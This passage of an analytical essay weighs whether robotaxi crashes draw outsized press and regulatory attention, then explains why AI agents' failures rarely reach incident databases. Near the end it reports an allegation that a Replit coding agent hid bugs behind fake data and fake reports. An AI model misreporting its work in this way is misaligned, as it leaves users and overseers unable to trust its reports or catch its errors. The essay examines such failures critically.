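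The phase comparison has a similar problem. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the scheme puts such months in a phase that never occurs in the official series, so the two could have agreed in at most 39 months (46%). They agreed in 13 of those 39, compared with about eight expected by chance.

The test still gives good reason not to use news-based incident counts to measure how many collisions happen. But it can't show that robotaxis get too much coverage, because the correlation between monthly stories and monthly collisions would have been the same if newspapers had published ten times as many stories about every crash, or a tenth as many.

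### Stories per crash

Measuring any excess coverage would require counting stories per robotaxi crash and per human-driven crash of similar severity. Abraham and colleagues come close to the first count, with an average of 7.5 reports for each incident in the database. But incidents usually enter the database because somebody wrote about them, so the average is of little use for estimating coverage of a typical crash, and the paper has no matching figure for human drivers.

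A rough calculation suggests that robotaxi collisions get far more coverage per crash than those of human drivers. The data that Abraham and colleagues used include 793 collision reports that companies filed with California, some for damage as minor as a scratched bumper. Dividing the 565 news reports by those collisions gives about 0.7 stories each. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers had about 500,000 police-reported crashes in four years, assuming the national average of 1.8 vehicles per crash. At 0.7 stories each, those crashes would have produced about 350,000 stories, or about 60 a day in each of the four areas. Local newsrooms almost certainly publish far fewer. The 0.7 figure could be too high because the 565 reports include stories about Teslas and other states, or too low because the database does not collect every story about a robotaxi.

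In October 2025 a Waymo car in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a corner shop in the Mission District. Neighbours built a shrine, newspapers across the country ran the story, and a city supervisor called for letting residents vote on whether to allow robotaxis. San Francisco had at least 20 traffic deaths in each of the preceding ten years, so 20 is a cautious figure for comparison. Even if a cat's death counted as much as a person's, KitKat's would have made up one twenty-first of the harm, and its attention ratio would have passed 1 once it got more than one in every 21 stories about these deaths. If a cat's death counted for a hundredth as much, the threshold would be about one story in 2,000.

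KitKat's death very probably passed the second threshold and may well have passed the first. But the case was chosen because it was famous, so it shows how lopsided coverage can get without showing what is typical. KitKat was also well known in the neighbourhood, and the local press might have run an obituary even if a delivery driver had killed it. It would be better to compare the coverage with that of other well-known pets killed by human drivers, though there may be too few cases to do so.

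The cat's death also had some value as evidence. Waymo said KitKat darted under the car as it was pulling away. Anyone with a toddler has reason to care whether a robotaxi can detect something small beside or beneath it, and a reporter could reasonably pursue that question at length.

### Blame for the same crash

Coverage may be heavy because readers react more strongly to a machine's mistake than to a person's. Real crashes differ in too many ways to test this cleanly. Zhang and colleagues instead described six crash scenarios to participants and varied only whether a human or an automated car was driving. In five of the six, participants blamed the automated car more than the human driver.

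This experiment resembles the test for salience bias in which officials see the same facts presented more or less vividly, but it changes a fact and keeps the vividness the same. Extra blame for the machine may be reasonable, because a company that puts thousands of identical cars on the road had time to anticipate the situation, while a human driver had a second or two. The experiment shows that people judge machines and human drivers by different standards, which would give editors a reason to run the story, but it doesn't show which standard is right.

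Awad and colleagues (2020) found the opposite pattern in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They asked people about hypothetical cases in which a car under shared human and machine control killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that the public might under-react to faulty automation in such cars, so leaving safety standards to juries could fail.

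The two results are compatible because they apply to different types of car. Zhang's finding is the closer guide to how people react to robotaxi crashes, since a robotaxi has no driver to share the blame. Awad's applies to private cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which are far more common and in which a person is supposed to be watching. If news coverage follows blame, the public could hear too much about robotaxis and too little about faults in driver assistance. This is a conjecture, because neither experiment measured coverage.

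Outside the laboratory, surveys found more fear of self-driving cars after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car, which had a safety driver on board, hit her as she pushed her bicycle across a road. In late 2017, AAA, the American motoring organisation, had found that 63% of US drivers would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In April 2018, the figure was 73%.

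A rise of ten percentage points in a few months is large, and since hardly anyone surveyed had been in a self-driving car, most of what they knew must have come from the news. But five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla using Autopilot crashed in California and killed its driver, so the survey can't isolate the effect of her death. The rise also wasn't necessarily an overreaction. Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles, and human drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles, so a death that early was a bad sign about the safety of Uber's cars. It was much weaker evidence about other companies' cars, which the survey question did not separate from Uber's.

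People have stayed wary of robotaxis even where the cars have become common. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026 (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Most were still sceptical of the cars' safety, and only 5% had recently used one. The survey doesn't show whether crash stories made them sceptical or whether they had never trusted driverless cars.

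### Novelty as a reason for coverage

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, responded to the IIHS study by asking people to judge these cars on consistent data from millions of miles. He contrasted this with "overreactions caused by a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. This is good advice for anyone deciding whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers, but it would be a bad rule for newspapers because an average over millions of miles can hide a new fault for months, especially one that has not yet hurt anybody. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly argues that a good overall record is not enough and that companies also have to deal with particular concentrations of risk.

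Novelty is a good reason for coverage when an event has signal value. The first robotaxi to drive into a flooded road may have a lot of it, while the year's 40,000th death caused by a human driver has almost none. If robotaxis get coverage for this reason, the coverage should fade as the cars become familiar and concentrate on types of failure that nobody has seen before. A tenth minor rear-end collision would get no more space than the same collision between two human drivers. Novelty would be a weak justification for covering the tenth collision just because the car had no driver.

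There is some evidence that coverage of robotaxi crashes has faded relative to the number of miles driven. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024. Over about the same period, Waymo's driverless mileage rose from around 0.3 million miles in 2021 to more than 39 million in 2024. Total autonomous driving grew less steeply, because companies were already driving millions of supervised test miles at the start, but incidents in the database still became much rarer per mile. Journalists may have lost interest in routine crashes, the cars may have become safer, or the volunteers who maintain the database may have turned to other kinds of AI failure. Counting the stories written about similar crashes in different years would help to separate these explanations.

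## Do regulators act on robotaxis out of proportion to the harm?

Heavy news coverage can drive away a robotaxi company's customers, but a regulator can shut the company down, so if vividness sways regulators as well as editors, its effect on regulators does more damage. Three cases since 2023 offer the best evidence, because in each a regulator took serious action and gave its reasons. A robotaxi badly injured a pedestrian in the first case, and nobody was hurt in the other two.

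### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman lists five failures. The Cruise car accelerated towards the pedestrian while she was in the crosswalk, because it predicted that she would be gone in time. It did not respond when the other car struck her, though its sensors registered the impact. It braked too late to avoid her, although a computer could have reacted fast enough to stop. As far as Koopman could tell, neither the car nor Cruise's support staff called emergency services. Finally, the car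 moved off again with her underneath. Koopman thinks an ordinary or inattentive driver might have done no better on the first four, but that no reasonable driver would have made the last mistake.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's commercial and driverless testing permits on October 24. According to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), the DMV issues a permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The DMV's main reasons for the suspension were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed it the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full footage on October 13. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found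 that poor internet connections had probably disrupted the video in some meetings with officials, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

The fines that followed were all for poor disclosure. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million because it had left the dragging out of its crash reports, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. It also paid California's utilities commission, which regulates taxi services, $112,500 for withholding information. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was little compared with the loss of the permits. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days of the suspension, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

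The fault alone probably did not require so severe a response. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had a credibility problem, but a software update was enough to correct the fault. The disclosure failure was harder to fix. The DMV depends on companies to tell it what their cars have done, so it cannot safely license one that leaves out the worst part of a crash. Concealment is therefore a good reason for a heavy penalty even when the underlying fault is rare. Since the DMV gave both reasons, nobody can tell how long a suspension would have lasted if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day.

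### Waymo and stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It paused, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing the extended stop arm and coming near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency's opening document, cites "Media Reports" as the prompt and lists one incident, no crashes and no injuries. NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had very likely happened already, because Waymo's software was driving about two million miles a week.

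The school district in Austin counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in autumn 2025. One car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, The Robot Report wrote. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that it had fixed the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

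*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, traces the fault to one software release, dated August 20, that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on. Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. Waymo knew of 12 resulting traffic citations and no collisions.

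Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, then filed the recall on December 10. The filing therefore didn't change the cars, but it put on record a defect and a remedy that NHTSA could later check. Waymo called the recall voluntary, but NHTSA can order one if it finds a safety defect, even if no one has been injured.

Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses. An Austin school official lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two of its cars, then recorded "another two or three violations", according to an account in the Oregon Legislature's files. At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a January 12 incident in Austin in which a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. Four other vehicles drove past the bus while the Waymo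 car waited. The car's software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", so the car drove past the bus, and another driver followed.

NHTSA opened its query into the December recall on November 6, 2026, noting that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. That could be true even if the fix reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was on most of the fleet for only about two months, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 40 in the eight school months that followed, the monthly rate would have halved. NHTSA will need Waymo's mileage near school buses to establish whether the fix helped.

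### Human drivers and the same law

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Each year, the state officials who oversee school transport ask bus drivers to count illegal passes on a single day, according to NASDPTS's *National Stop Arm Violation Count*. In the latest count, 101,334 bus drivers, about 26% of the national total, reported 56,024 passes. Scaling that up to every bus and a 180-day school year gives 38.4 million passes, according to School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026).

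The estimate is rough because bus drivers count illegal passes while doing their jobs, and the psychologist Michael Hout has pointed out that researchers also need to know how many drivers stopped legally, as School Transportation News reported in *illegal school bus passing numbers indicate decrease still too many*. But even if the true figure were half as large, the federal response to Waymo would look far out of proportion judged by numbers alone. Claims Journal reported that schools in Austin and Atlanta had documented 25 passes by Waymo cars, fewer than one for every million estimated passes by human drivers.

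The direct danger was also very small. School Bus Fleet reports that five children died while getting on or off school buses in 2025–26, and passing cars may not have caused all of those deaths. So there was at most about one death for every 7.7 million illegal passes. If Waymo's passes were as dangerous as other drivers', the 25 documented ones together had about a 1 in 300,000 chance of killing a child.

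Raw counts make Waymo look better than rates per mile do, though, because it has so few cars. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that by March 2026, Austin had recorded more than 20 cases that school year of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and thousands by all vehicles, mostly with human drivers. Waymo's published mileage implies that it was driving about 14 million miles a year in Austin. The city has nearly a million people, and if they drive as much as the average American, its traffic probably totals around 10 billion miles a year. Waymo would then account for about 0.14% of the driving, and its 20 violations would match the average rate per mile only if all vehicles together had committed about 14,000. If the total was 5,000, Waymo's rate was nearly three times the average.

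This calculation ignores differences in where and when the cars drive. Still, it suggests that Waymo could be worse than human drivers in this one respect while having far fewer crashes overall.

### The freeway bar

California barred Waymo from freeways after an earlier attempt to fix the same kind of problem. On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, and the DMV imposed restrictions and required corrections. Waymo then recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after its cars had entered highway work zones at least 13 times, ABC7 News reported. On November 5, three cars entered a closure on Route 101.

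The DMV changed the terms of Waymo's permits without withdrawing them. It restricted both the commercial and driverless testing permits, MyNewsLA reported in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the reason was "recurring incursions" into zones with construction crews and equipment, and that the attempt to get around highway patrol cars also contributed. The freeway ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault.

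Waymo went further than the order required and stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had been offering them in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 19 it filed two more recalls, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep going, and the other for problems at intersections where a person is directing traffic by hand. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, cites a report that the recalls cover 3,871 cars and that Waymo had already released an update for the intersection problem. It was still working on a fix for the freeway problem.

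The lack of a fix supports the DMV's decision. In the school-bus case, Waymo could fix the software and keep driving, but in November it had no fix for closed freeway lanes. The ban was also narrow, since the cars could still operate on city streets, where they do most of their driving.

### Judges and identical crashes

Judges also influence how harshly robotaxis are treated, because they decide who pays after a crash. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) tested 967 judges, nearly all trial judges, at conferences in the United States and Canada. Each judge read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled the driver or the car's sensors. About half read that a person was driving, and the rest read that the taxi drove itself. All of them read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates.

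In the first experiment, the pedestrian was jaywalking and glancing at her phone, and 518 judges divided the blame between her and the taxi (another 13 gave no answer). On average, they assigned 52% to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human-driven one. Based on the published test result, the difference is about 0.37 standard deviations, which is fairly modest. It could still matter a lot to the pedestrian, because in the states concerned someone who is mostly to blame gets no compensation. She could recover something if the taxi got at least half the blame, and 67% of judges assigned that much to the self-driving taxi, compared with 51% for the human-driven one.

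Some judges read that the driver was called Brad, Bonnie or DeShawn. Bonnie received 47% of the blame on average and Brad 39%. The difference in blame between Bonnie and the self-driving car was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the taxi company had accepted liability and 436 judges were asked to set damages for pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 for the self-driving taxi and $256,000 for the human-driven one, a difference of 29%. The median was $100,000 in both conditions, so the typical judge showed no bias. The gap came from unusually low and high awards. Nine judges awarded nothing when the taxi drove itself, compared with 21 when a person was driving. Awards of $1 million or more were somewhat more common for the self-driving taxi, but that difference could have been due to chance. The overall effect was statistically significant, though more than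 a fifth of the judges gave no figure. The effect was much larger among Republicans, whose average award was $365,000 for the self-driving taxi and $172,000 for the human-driven one.

Rachlinski and Wistrich call both results bias, but they concede that the first may be reasonable, since engineers could have tested for glare in advance. The difference in damages is harder to defend, because the injury and the company paying were the same.

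Like the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, these are weak evidence of salience bias, because both versions were equally dry. They are better evidence of a prejudice against machines, which could make officials stricter with robotaxis even if no crash made the news. Neither experiment had judges decide what a whole fleet may do next, which is a regulator's job.

### One fault in every car

The best reason to regulate robotaxis more strictly than individual drivers is that the cars share software. One driver's misjudgement of a school bus is little evidence of how other drivers will behave, but Waymo's August 2025 release made the same mistake possible in every car that received it. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) warns that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before a company withdrew it. A large power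 cut that disabled traffic lights could have a similar effect, because every car would face the same unfamiliar situation at once. A forecast that treats crashes as independent events would underestimate this risk.

Shared software also makes errors easier to correct. Waymo owns its cars and updated all of them in 12 days, without going through dealers or individual owners. There is no comparable fix for the 38.4 million passes by human drivers, whom police have to identify and fine one by one. The survey's annual estimate fell by only 2.3% last year.

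Acting before anyone is hurt makes sense for the same reasons, though the size of the benefit depends on the fault. For school buses the benefit is small. Even if Waymo's documented passes rose a hundredfold, to 2,500, the chance that any of them would kill a child would be only about 1 in 3,000, at the human rate of deaths per pass. The case for NHTSA's action therefore has to rest on the low cost of a fix and on the possibility that software that can misread a stop arm may also be misreading more important signals. In the freeway case, the immediate danger to road workers was much greater and was enough to justify acting.

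### Negligence and good averages

A robotaxi company can answer all this by pointing to its overall record, and Waymo's is very good, but Koopman predicts that the public won't accept that answer. After each serious crash, people will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves, and they will give the company no credit for crashes that never happened. Koopman imagines robotaxis cutting annual road deaths from 40,000 to 40, with all 40 caused by horrific mistakes that no human driver would make, and suspects that people might reject robotaxis even then.

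This prediction may well be correct, but it doesn't show that the public would be right. Someone who ignores 39,960 saved lives because the remaining deaths are shocking is showing salience bias.

Koopman and Widen have a better argument, based on negligence. A person is negligent if they take less care than an ordinarily prudent person would in the same circumstances. A driver who runs a stop sign and hits a pedestrian is still responsible despite a clean 30-year record, and there is no obvious reason to treat a company differently. Koopman and Widen also ask readers to imagine that automated cars halve total deaths, but that everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. That pattern would point to a specific fault that engineers could probably correct, and the drop in total deaths would not excuse leaving it uncorrected.

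In 2017, the researchers Kalra and Groves argued that automated cars should be deployed as soon as they are even slightly safer than human drivers, because people will die in ordinary crashes while engineers try to perfect the technology. Koopman and Widen object that this exposes today's road users to danger for benefits that may not arrive. Their objection is strongest when a company has not yet shown that its cars are safer. It applied to Cruise, whose claim to crash far less often than human ride-hail drivers rested on only a few million driverless miles. It is much weaker against Waymo, at least for injuries.

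How much the two sides disagree depends on what the regulator does. A recall by software update keeps the cars on the road, so it sacrifices almost no safety and satisfies the demand to correct negligent behaviour. Suspending a service can push passengers into cars with human drivers. At the crash rates Waymo and IIHS report, each million miles that moved from Waymo to human drivers would cause roughly one to three extra injury crashes. The freeway bar would probably cause fewer, since freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets and some passengers will take a slower Waymo instead. The bar was worth imposing if it prevents more serious harm in work zones than it causes. Nobody knows yet whether it does, but three work-zone entries in one day after a recall made the risk hard to dismiss.

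### How much salience explains

Much of the difference in how regulators treat robotaxis and human drivers comes from how the law divides responsibility. NHTSA regulates vehicles and their manufacturers, while states license drivers and police enforce traffic law. NHTSA therefore has no defect to investigate when a person illegally passes a stopped school bus, but it can investigate the same act as a possible vehicle defect when software is driving. It would have this power even if robotaxi failures attracted little attention.

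NHTSA's other cases suggest that it did not single Waymo out. Between October 23 and November 6, 2026, the agency opened three queries into whether earlier recalls had worked, including one on Waymo's. Another followed five complaints that the rear-view camera image in some Ford pickups still froze after a repair, along with similar failures that Ford had reported. A week later, NHTSA opened an investigation into a child's car seat after five reports that a chest clip had broken into pieces. By those standards, dozens of cars passing school buses after a supposed fix would have justified a query even without publicity.

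NHTSA has also closed an investigation into Waymo. The case, which covered collisions and possible traffic violations, including problems at construction zones, ended in July 2025 after two recalls (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). A regulator driven by public alarm would have found it difficult to close the case. Given what happened on freeways the next year, NHTSA may even have closed it too early.

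Company conduct explains most of how severely regulators treated Cruise and some of the pressure on Waymo, which had told Austin's schools that the problem was fixed when it wasn't. What regulators could infer from a repeated failure explains much of the rest. Both the 2026 query and the freeway bar came after a remedy had apparently failed, and regulators could have learned that just as well from a written report as from a video.

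Salience may have affected when the DMV barred Waymo from freeways. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the clip of the car trying to pass the highway patrol went viral. The DMV cited that incident as one of its reasons. But the work-zone entries alone were sufficient grounds for the bar, so it is poor evidence that regulators do more than the facts warrant.

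Publicity most clearly affected which incidents NHTSA investigated. A mandatory crash report prompted its inquiry into the girl's injury in Santa Monica, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo did not have to file such a report when one of its cars passed a bus in Atlanta without hitting anyone, so the agency learned of that incident from the news. Waymo's own monitoring had caught a car doing much the same thing that day. If nobody had filmed or reported the Atlanta incident, the company might have corrected the software without NHTSA hearing of the fault.

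## Why many failures of AI agents go unnoticed

The Atlanta school-bus incident happened on a public street, in front of children. An error inside an insurance office is much harder for outsiders to learn about. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which deals with public databases such as the AI Incident Database, divides the process by which outsiders learn of an event into six stages. Some events get no further at each stage. Regulators and reporters depend on most of the same stages.

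### The six stages

A harm enters a public database only if it passes all of these:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and somebody is able to notice it.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: somebody or something makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

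In one hypothetical case, a robotaxi knocks down a cyclist at a junction in daylight. In another, a health insurer's AI agent misreads a policy and refuses to pay for a knee scan that the policy covers.

The cyclist, the bystanders and the car's sensors all detect the crash immediately. The patient learns from a letter that the insurer has refused to pay, but not that it should have paid. She would have to read the policy closely to find that out, and many people will assume that the insurer is right. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, draws a similar contrast between coding, where errors surface quickly because a program can check the output, and legal work, which a qualified person has to assess. Interpreting an insurance policy is much closer to legal work than to coding.

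The robotaxi crash is easy to attribute to AI because nobody was in the driver's seat. The insurer's refusal letter may look the same whether a person or an agent made the decision. If the patient appeals and wins, a reviewer may correct the file without asking what caused the mistake.

The refusal is at least recorded, because insurers keep claim files. But the file may contain only the decision and a standard reason, with no trace of the passage that the agent misread. The robotaxi's video and logs are far more detailed.

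At the disclosure stage, federal rules require the robotaxi company to report the crash because the car hit a cyclist. The cyclist and bystanders may also talk to a reporter. But the insurer has no general duty to publish its AI agent's mistakes and has good commercial reasons not to, and the patient may not want to discuss her knee with a journalist.

Whether an incident database records a failure depends on how the database finds its material. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the submissions. Most contributors had read an article and passed it on. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a larger monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Neither database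 is likely to include a single refused scan unless a news outlet covers it.

A pattern of refusals might fall outside an incident database's scope even if a single refusal fits. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. The incidents came from two databases that define an incident as a single event, and one also requires it to be sudden. Li and colleagues warn that harms that build up over time are unlikely to surface in such databases. For example, if thousands of patients gradually stop claiming for scans because they expect a refusal, there is no single event to record.

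### How small losses at each stage add up

Suppose the crash has a 0.95 chance of passing each stage and the refusal has a 0.3 chance. These figures are invented. Each is the chance of passing a stage for an event that has passed all the earlier ones, so multiplying them gives the chance of reaching the database:

**crash: 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74, or 74%**

**refused claim: 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07%**

The crash is about three times as likely to pass any one stage as the refusal is, but about a thousand times as likely to pass all six. If there were 100 such crashes and 100,000 such refusals, the database would contain about 73 of each. A reader who took the database as a fair sample would think the two problems were equally common.

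Fixing only one stage would make few more failures visible. If every wrongly refused patient learned that the insurer had made a mistake, but nothing else changed, the share of refusals that became visible would rise only from 0.07% to 0.24%.

The refusals that reach the database will also be atypical. Suppose 1% of the patients have a lawyer, which raises the chance that their case passes each stage to 0.9. About 53% of their cases would reach the database, where they would make up nearly nine-tenths of all refusals. Anyone studying those entries might conclude that wrongly refused patients usually sue.

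Mengesha and colleagues offer a comparison between automated vehicles and chatbots, though not agents. They estimated that in 2025 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about four million US conversations. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year, or about one for every 330,000 conversations, and only six of the entries were about individual people. Mengesha and colleagues did not have to estimate crashes of automated vehicles, because they could count 1,021 in 2025 from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

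The estimate of four million is rough and probably too high. It is based on how often OpenAI's models gave poor answers in challenging test conversations, and applies that rate to every chatbot. A poor answer also doesn't always do harm. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would be only one entry for every 3,300 conversations.

Well-publicised events, by contrast, can be counted more than once. A search of the OECD monitor for chatbots and self-harm found 77 entries for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained. The monitor groups articles over four days, so later coverage of the same event can create a new entry. Crashes that stay in the news for months could therefore be counted several times, which would widen the gap in entries between crashes and refused claims.

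Someone may still have noticed a failure that is missing from a database. Programmers catch many of a coding agent's errors in testing and fix them before they harm anyone, so nobody outside the company needs to hear about most of them.

### Undetected, delayed, scattered, misattributed or concealed

The invented ledger agent's wrong figures are undetected, because nobody checks them.

Other failures are discovered too late for anyone to trace them. Suppose an agent drafts a supply contract and leaves out the clause that protects the buyer's deposit if the supplier goes bankrupt. The omission makes no difference until the supplier goes bankrupt three years later and the buyer loses the deposit. By then the buyer may have deleted the agent's logs and switched to another product, so its lawyers can see that the clause is missing but can't find out why.

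Some failures cost each person too little to be worth a complaint. If an electricity company's billing agent mistakenly adds 40 cents to every monthly bill, each customer loses $4.80 a year, and a million customers lose $4.8 million in total. A regulator could recover the money, but only if somebody notices that the same error is on everyone's bill.

In a misattributed failure, somebody notices the harm but blames the wrong cause. A hospital's scheduling agent might cancel an appointment without telling the patient, and the clinic might then record that the patient failed to attend. People can also wrongly blame the software. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reports from an industry conference that Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, complained of "accountability laundering", in which companies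 excuse a failure by saying that the algorithm did it. If a manager's decision caused the failure, blaming the software adds a false case to the count of AI failures.

Concealment can be deliberate, as when Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its crash reports. A company that discovers its agent has underpaid customers might likewise repay them on condition that they keep quiet. But an agent's output can also hide an error when nobody intends it to. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, alleged in 2025 that a coding agent made by Replit kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The agent may have had no motive, since a language model can hide an error simply by producing plausible text, as the assistant that Wu studied did.

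A legal duty to report would help when people deliberately conceal a failure, because they already know about it. It wouldn't help in the case of the ledger, where the office doesn't know there is anything to report.

### Slow violence

Writers on the environment have faced a similar problem. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, Nixon (2011) uses "slow violence" for destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, is scattered across time and space, and is typically not regarded as violence. His examples include toxic waste, climate change and the radioactive aftermath of weapons tests. He argues that news media favour violence that is "event focused, time bound, and body bound". When somebody falls ill years after exposure to a pesticide, reporters have no obvious day on which to run the story.

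Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its ‘slow violence’ to human rights*, applies the idea to AI. Teo argues that people are increasingly unable to understand the harms AI systems do to them or to hold anyone accountable. The patient with the refused scan is in that position if she doesn't know an agent handled her claim.

The term fits some AI failures better than others. The ledger agent's errors are scattered but not slow, because each one shorts a customer as soon as the payment goes out. Harm from chatbots can be slow in Nixon's sense. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, describes a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a persona on the chatbot service Character.AI. It notes that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold.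 Checking each message separately could therefore miss the danger.

In *Slow violence and toxic geographies*, the geographer Thom Davies questions the part of Nixon's definition that says the harm is out of sight, asking who is supposed to be unable to see it. Davies did long-term fieldwork in a heavily polluted part of Louisiana, where residents saw the effects of pollution in their everyday lives. Davies concludes that slow violence persists because these people's stories do not count, rather than because there are too few striking stories.

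Regulators may know about an agent's failures and still not act, which is an important challenge to the idea that salience bias explains why these failures get so little attention. Some patients will know that their insurer is wrong and will have spent hours on the phone explaining why. If a regulator has received many of their complaints and does nothing, it has ignored the failure, and better detection would not help.

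Some evidence suggests that victims' status affects how companies respond to harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found only 48 with a tagged response, such as an acknowledgement from the company responsible. When companies acknowledged harm, organisations tended to get more substantial responses than individual users, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and 48 incidents are too few to be conclusive.

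### The Agent Incident Registry

General databases of AI incidents cover every kind of AI, from deepfakes to face recognition. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues events involving agents specifically. As of September 2026, the registry had 487 records of events disclosed since 2022.

The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, news reports and court records. They found 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left the 487 records. Every record has a link to a source and a word-for-word supporting quotation. The researchers set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve the evidence. A second person reviewed all the records but could see the first person's labels, so the review was not an independent test of the labelling.

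Most of the records describe security weaknesses or attacks rather than accidents. In 285 of them, somebody found or demonstrated a security weakness, and only five of these records involved real harm. Another 110 are attacks or attempted attacks by outsiders. The remaining 92 are failures with no attacker, and 87 of these did real harm.

People have little reason to publicise a failure that hurt nobody, so few such failures enter the registry, and the 95% figure does not mean that 95% of agents' own failures are harmful. Kumar and colleagues state that their data cannot give failure rates. The registry does not measure exposure, and it omits failures that nobody disclosed. People also rarely report safeguards that worked. Each record counts once, whether it involves one victim or a million.

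The counts depend heavily on who chooses to publish. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records (22%) in the main analysis, which covers actions by generative AI systems.

The 92 failures without an attacker are also a more mixed group than the registry's name suggests. The published counts imply that 44 involved physical machines with some form of autonomous control, a category that would include self-driving cars. Only 38 involved generative AI agents that took the harmful or risky action themselves. In the other ten, the AI did not act. For example, a person may have relied on its output.

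Thirty-eight is almost certainly a tiny fraction of the true number of failures in real offices, given how much damage even the best models did in the editing tests by Laban and colleagues. These tests are only indirect evidence that many failures go unnoticed, because nobody knows how many errors staff catch in time in real work or how much harm the rest do.

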